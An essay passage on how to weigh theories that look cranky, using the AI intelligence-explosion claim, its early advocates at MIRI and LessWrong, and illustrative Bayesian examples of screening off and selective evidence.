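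None of these lists shows how often the same marks appear among scientists who were right, and without that figure nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio. Bauer argues in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct* that the research on N-rays and polywater involved practices that are hard to distinguish from those of revolutionary science. Successful theorists also coin new terms. If 80 per cent of cranks and 60 per cent of successful theorists do so, coining new terms is only weak evidence that someone is a crank.

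### What each mark is evidence of

The marks describe different things, and few of them bear directly on whether a theory is true.

| Mark | What it describes | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions having gone to school, as if this were evidence of sanity | the person | almost nothing |
| Thinks himself a genius, or compares himself to Galileo | the person | his reliability, since he may ignore corrections |
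| Works outside the journals and societies of the field | the community | its reliability, since fewer people catch its mistakes |
| Leaves important terms undefined | the argument | how much support the argument gives |
| Answers each criticism with a new excuse | the argument | how much support it gives, and the arguer's reliability |
| Contradicts a well-tested theory | the claim | truth |
| Makes no testable prediction | the claim | how much anyone can learn about its truth |

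A claim that contradicts a well-tested theory is probably false because all the evidence for the theory counts against the claim. The explosion claim does not contradict any known law of nature.

Good's argument in its bare form would get the 50 points Baez assigns for making no testable predictions. The paper's opening claim about humanity's survival would also have put many readers off if it had come from an unknown author.

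### The genetic fallacy and its limit

The genetic fallacy is treating a claim's origin as proof that it is true or false. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemical theories, but benzene does contain a ring of carbon atoms.

Some criticism of AI forecasts comes close to this fallacy. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how Gebru and Torres traced the idea that AI could wipe out humanity to a bundle of movements that they named TESCREAL, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. This history may explain why many people in the technology industry hold the belief, but it can't show that the belief is false. It can still weaken one argument in its favour. If those people would have believed it whether or not it was true, their number is not evidence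 for it. (The acronym is also a reminder that critics coin terms as readily as believers.)

Where a theory comes from matters more when a reader can't check the argument and has to rely on the person making it. A crank is usually about as likely to endorse a false theory as a true one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so the endorsement is little evidence either way, like the time shown on a stopped clock. How a theory looks can matter more, because it changes which past cases the theory resembles and therefore the reader's starting credence.

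### A worked example of screening off

Suppose a historian collects 1,000 old theories that looked cranky when they first appeared and 100 speculations by respected researchers, and finds that 5 of the cranky-looking theories and 10 of the speculations were true. These figures are invented, but the difference in rates is plausible, because respected researchers usually discard their worst ideas after talking to colleagues.

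A reader who hears a new speculation from a respected researcher should therefore start at 10 per cent, while one who hears a cranky-looking theory should start at 0.5 per cent. The odds are 1 to 9 in the first case and 1 to 199 in the second, about 22 times lower. At 0.5 per cent, the foundation in the earlier example would no longer pay for its study.

Now suppose people check all 1,100 theories for mistakes, first as careful lay readers and then with the help of experts, and that they never reject a true theory.

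| Stage | Cranky-looking theories left | Respectable theories left | Credence in a cranky-looking one | Credence in a respectable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 5 true, 995 false | 10 true, 90 false | 0.5% | 10% |
| After the lay check | 5 true, 95 false | 10 true, 80 false | 5% | 11% |
| After the expert check | 5 true, 5 false | 10 true, 10 false | 50% | 50% |

The lay readers eliminate 900 of the cranky-looking theories because many contain obvious mistakes. They eliminate only 10 of the respectable ones, whose authors had already corrected most such mistakes. After this check, the odds for the two groups still differ, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 22.

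After the expert check, appearance makes no difference. In technical terms, the result of that check screens off the appearance, which means that once a reader knows the result, the appearance says nothing further about whether the theory is true. In symbols,

P(true | passed the expert check, looks cranky) = P(true | passed the expert check)

The experts have found the kinds of mistake that made the cranky-looking theories less reliable, but they haven't proved either kind of theory, since half of those that remain are false. Appearance would still count if cranks also invented data more often than respected researchers and the experts checked only the reasoning.

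The mathematician G. H. Hardy made a check of this kind in 1913, when Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras, sent him pages of unproved formulas. Hardy recognised some and proved others, and Ramanujan became one of the most celebrated mathematicians of the century. A reader without Hardy's training could have seen only that an unknown man with no degree was claiming remarkable discoveries, and would have been right to start with a low credence.

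### The early advocates of the self-improvement claim

Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to promote the idea after 2000, has no university degree. He helped found the institute that became MIRI, and later the website LessWrong, where he and others discussed the subject in a vocabulary that was mostly their own. This looked cranky by Gardner's standards.

Critics complained that this group avoided the normal scrutiny of academic work. After a panel of AI experts was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why their opinion didn't worry him. Yudkowsky answered that the panel's report listed no arguments, so he suspected its members had made snap judgements. He thought that people who know enough to evaluate the arguments should do that instead of guessing whose authority counts for more. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky had not put his main arguments into a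 compact paper for a standard journal, and had not asked the panel members for their reasons either.

Yudkowsky was right that once we know an expert's reasons, the expert's authority can stop adding evidence. But he didn't know the panel's reasons, so its opinion still counted as evidence. Some members might have had a good objection that didn't appear in the report. Likewise, anyone who had not worked through Yudkowsky's many essays could reasonably go by the fact that few specialists had endorsed them.

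Yudkowsky had written a chapter on AI risk for a book that Bostrom co-edited, and he offered to show it to any expert who asked. He also named Chalmers as an outsider whose criticism he would have taken seriously, because Chalmers analyzed the argument step by step. Chalmers's 2010 paper then gave academics the kind of compact version of the argument that Hanson had wanted.

Peer review might have helped less than the critics supposed. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, which they chose from two selective databases because they expected papers there to have passed rigorous scrutiny. They still found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims". Their review covers existential risk in general, not self-improvement in particular, but it suggests that reviewers struggle to filter claims they can't test, so the lack of peer review is weaker evidence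 against a theory here than it would be in chemistry.

The charge of insularity is harder to answer. In a discussion on LessWrong, someone remarked that MIRI's hiring selected for philosophical competence and so indirectly for people who agreed with its philosophy. A critic replied that this was bad for the group's collective judgement. If an institute hires people partly because they agree with it, the fact that all its staff expect an intelligence explosion is little more evidence than the founder's opinion alone.

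A third complaint is that the group preferred arguments to experiments. In *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (2015), a member who had run a reading group on Yudkowsky's writings objected to confident conclusions about AI drawn only from thought experiments and analogies. One such analogy was that humans could no more predict a superintelligence than a chimpanzee could predict a human. He replied that humans, unlike chimpanzees, can use abstract models to reason about things that defy their intuition, as physicists do with eleven-dimensional space.

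He contrasted this with research on asteroids. When scientists realised that an impact could be catastrophic, they built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, sent probes to learn what they are made of, and fired projectiles at test targets to study the damage. He wanted AI researchers to list what they didn't know in the same way, then run experiments to find out.

One commenter supported doing experiments when possible, but said that people who insist on them may study what is easy to measure instead of what matters most. The commenter also pointed out that the asteroid comparison was itself an analogy. Another argued that people need thought experiments to choose which hypotheses to test. The former organiser accepted that thought experiments can reveal confusion, but denied that they are evidence. He wrote that Einstein used them to explain relativity, and that real experiments proved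 Einstein right.

In 2015, defenders could reasonably reply that there was little to measure about self-improvement, because hardly any AI systems were doing AI research. That reply is much weaker now that METR has published measurements, and an advocate who still relies on the chimpanzee comparison is ignoring better evidence.

Yudkowsky fits the definition of a crank less well than the outward signs suggest. He first wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, then concluded that doing so would probably be disastrous. He has also said that his biggest regret about his early essays was not making them more practical. Both examples show that he can admit mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about how he treats objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which he has expected all along.

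### Kruel's complaint

Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the LessWrong group, said he lacked the education to distinguish the idea of an intelligence explosion from others that sounded sane to him but might be bunk. His examples included antimatter weapons, planet-eating black holes from particle accelerators, and "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes everything. He could only treat all these ideas as extraordinary claims and ask for a larger, educated audience to assess them. Otherwise, he feared, their enormous stakes would sway him, as in a Pascal's mugging.

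Someone replied, correctly, that these ideas differ greatly in how implausible they are and in what way, but that doesn't help a person who can't tell which is which. Kruel's situation matched the first row of the table, before any check, and he was right to ask for the checks in the later rows.

Physicists had already done this for the black holes. Assessment of the explosion claim has been slower and has not settled the question, but it has shown that the claim depends on the returns to research and the supply of computers, which have nothing to do with grey goo. If someone still finds the two ideas equally plausible, that mostly reflects how much they know about the subjects and is weak evidence about the ideas themselves.

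### What changed when the heads of laboratories agreed

Good was a respected statistician when he published the argument. If one reader first hears it from Good and another from an anonymous post on LessWrong, the table gives them starting credences of 10 and 0.5 per cent for the same argument. Once they share what they know, they can't both be right. Both should take into account that a respected researcher proposed it. Less respectable people supporting it later doesn't cancel that evidence, because nearly every popular true belief has some cranks among its supporters.

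When the heads of the largest AI companies took up the idea, their support didn't fix any step of Good's argument. Outsiders could still treat that support as evidence, though weaker evidence because the companies have a financial interest in the idea.

The executives also did not all reach the idea independently of the early advocates. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in human-level AI. So we can't conclude from the executives' agreement that a second group reached the same answer independently.

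Someone who dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2008 only because of the people who believed it has largely lost that reason, so their credence should rise even if they have learned nothing new about AI. If this seems absurd to them, they probably gave appearance too much weight. But someone who rejected the idea because ideas become harder to find can keep that reason, whoever now believes in an explosion.

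### When a good argument should not persuade

The lay check in the table works only if false theories fail it more often than true ones. Gardner warned that a brilliant crank can make the check useless by building a complex theory whose parts fit together well and anticipating every objection. He cites George Bernard Shaw's account of a meeting where a believer in a flat Earth silenced every objector because he had heard their arguments hundreds of times, so an audience that judged only by who answered objections would have believed him.

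An advocate can also mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose sixteen facts are relevant to a claim. Eight each double the odds that it is true and eight each halve them, so together they change nothing. If an advocate presents only the eight favourable facts, they seem to multiply the odds by 2^8, or 256. A listener who took them for a fair sample would raise the claim's probability from 0.5 per cent to 56 per cent. Listeners can protect themselves by asking whether the advocate could have found eight such facts even if the claim were false. Here the advocate could have, so the facts should change the listener's estimate very little until someone has presented the other side.

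In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, whose theories were equally convincing but incompatible. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Since they couldn't all be right, he decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would believe the professors of archaeology.

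Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to a person as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and they should keep their original credence. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks people who are easily out-argued are right to reject any conclusion that sounds weird, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything.

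His advice needs two adjustments for the self-improvement claim. First, he says he refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that a maverick historian is right, but having low credence in a claim doesn't require ruling it out. Second, he could rely on archaeologists who largely agreed with one another, whereas AI researchers are divided. Readers who distrust their own judgement here can ignore the cleverest essays on both sides and still learn from repeated measurements of the pace of research, since a persuasive writer has less control over the results.

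Alexander admits that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to end up as terrorists or homeopaths, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. If everyone had refused to consider weird arguments about AI, nobody would have worked out what to measure before the measurements became possible.

### Believing something because people mock it

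Some people make the opposite mistake and treat ridicule as a sign of truth. *A Measure for Crackpots* (Gruenberger, 1962) includes this in a checklist of thirteen items and calls it the "Fulton non sequitur". People laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat and he was right, so someone who is laughed at concludes that he must be right too. Gardner quotes a 1931 preface in which a believer in a flat Earth accepts scorn and ridicule as a consequence of clinging to the truth.

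The mistake is to confuse two figures from the worked example. One in three of the true theories looked cranky, but only one in 200 of the cranky-looking theories was true.

Gardner described the theory that the universe is expanding as still highly debatable for lack of data, according to Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002). The theory is now almost certain because astronomers have since collected the data.
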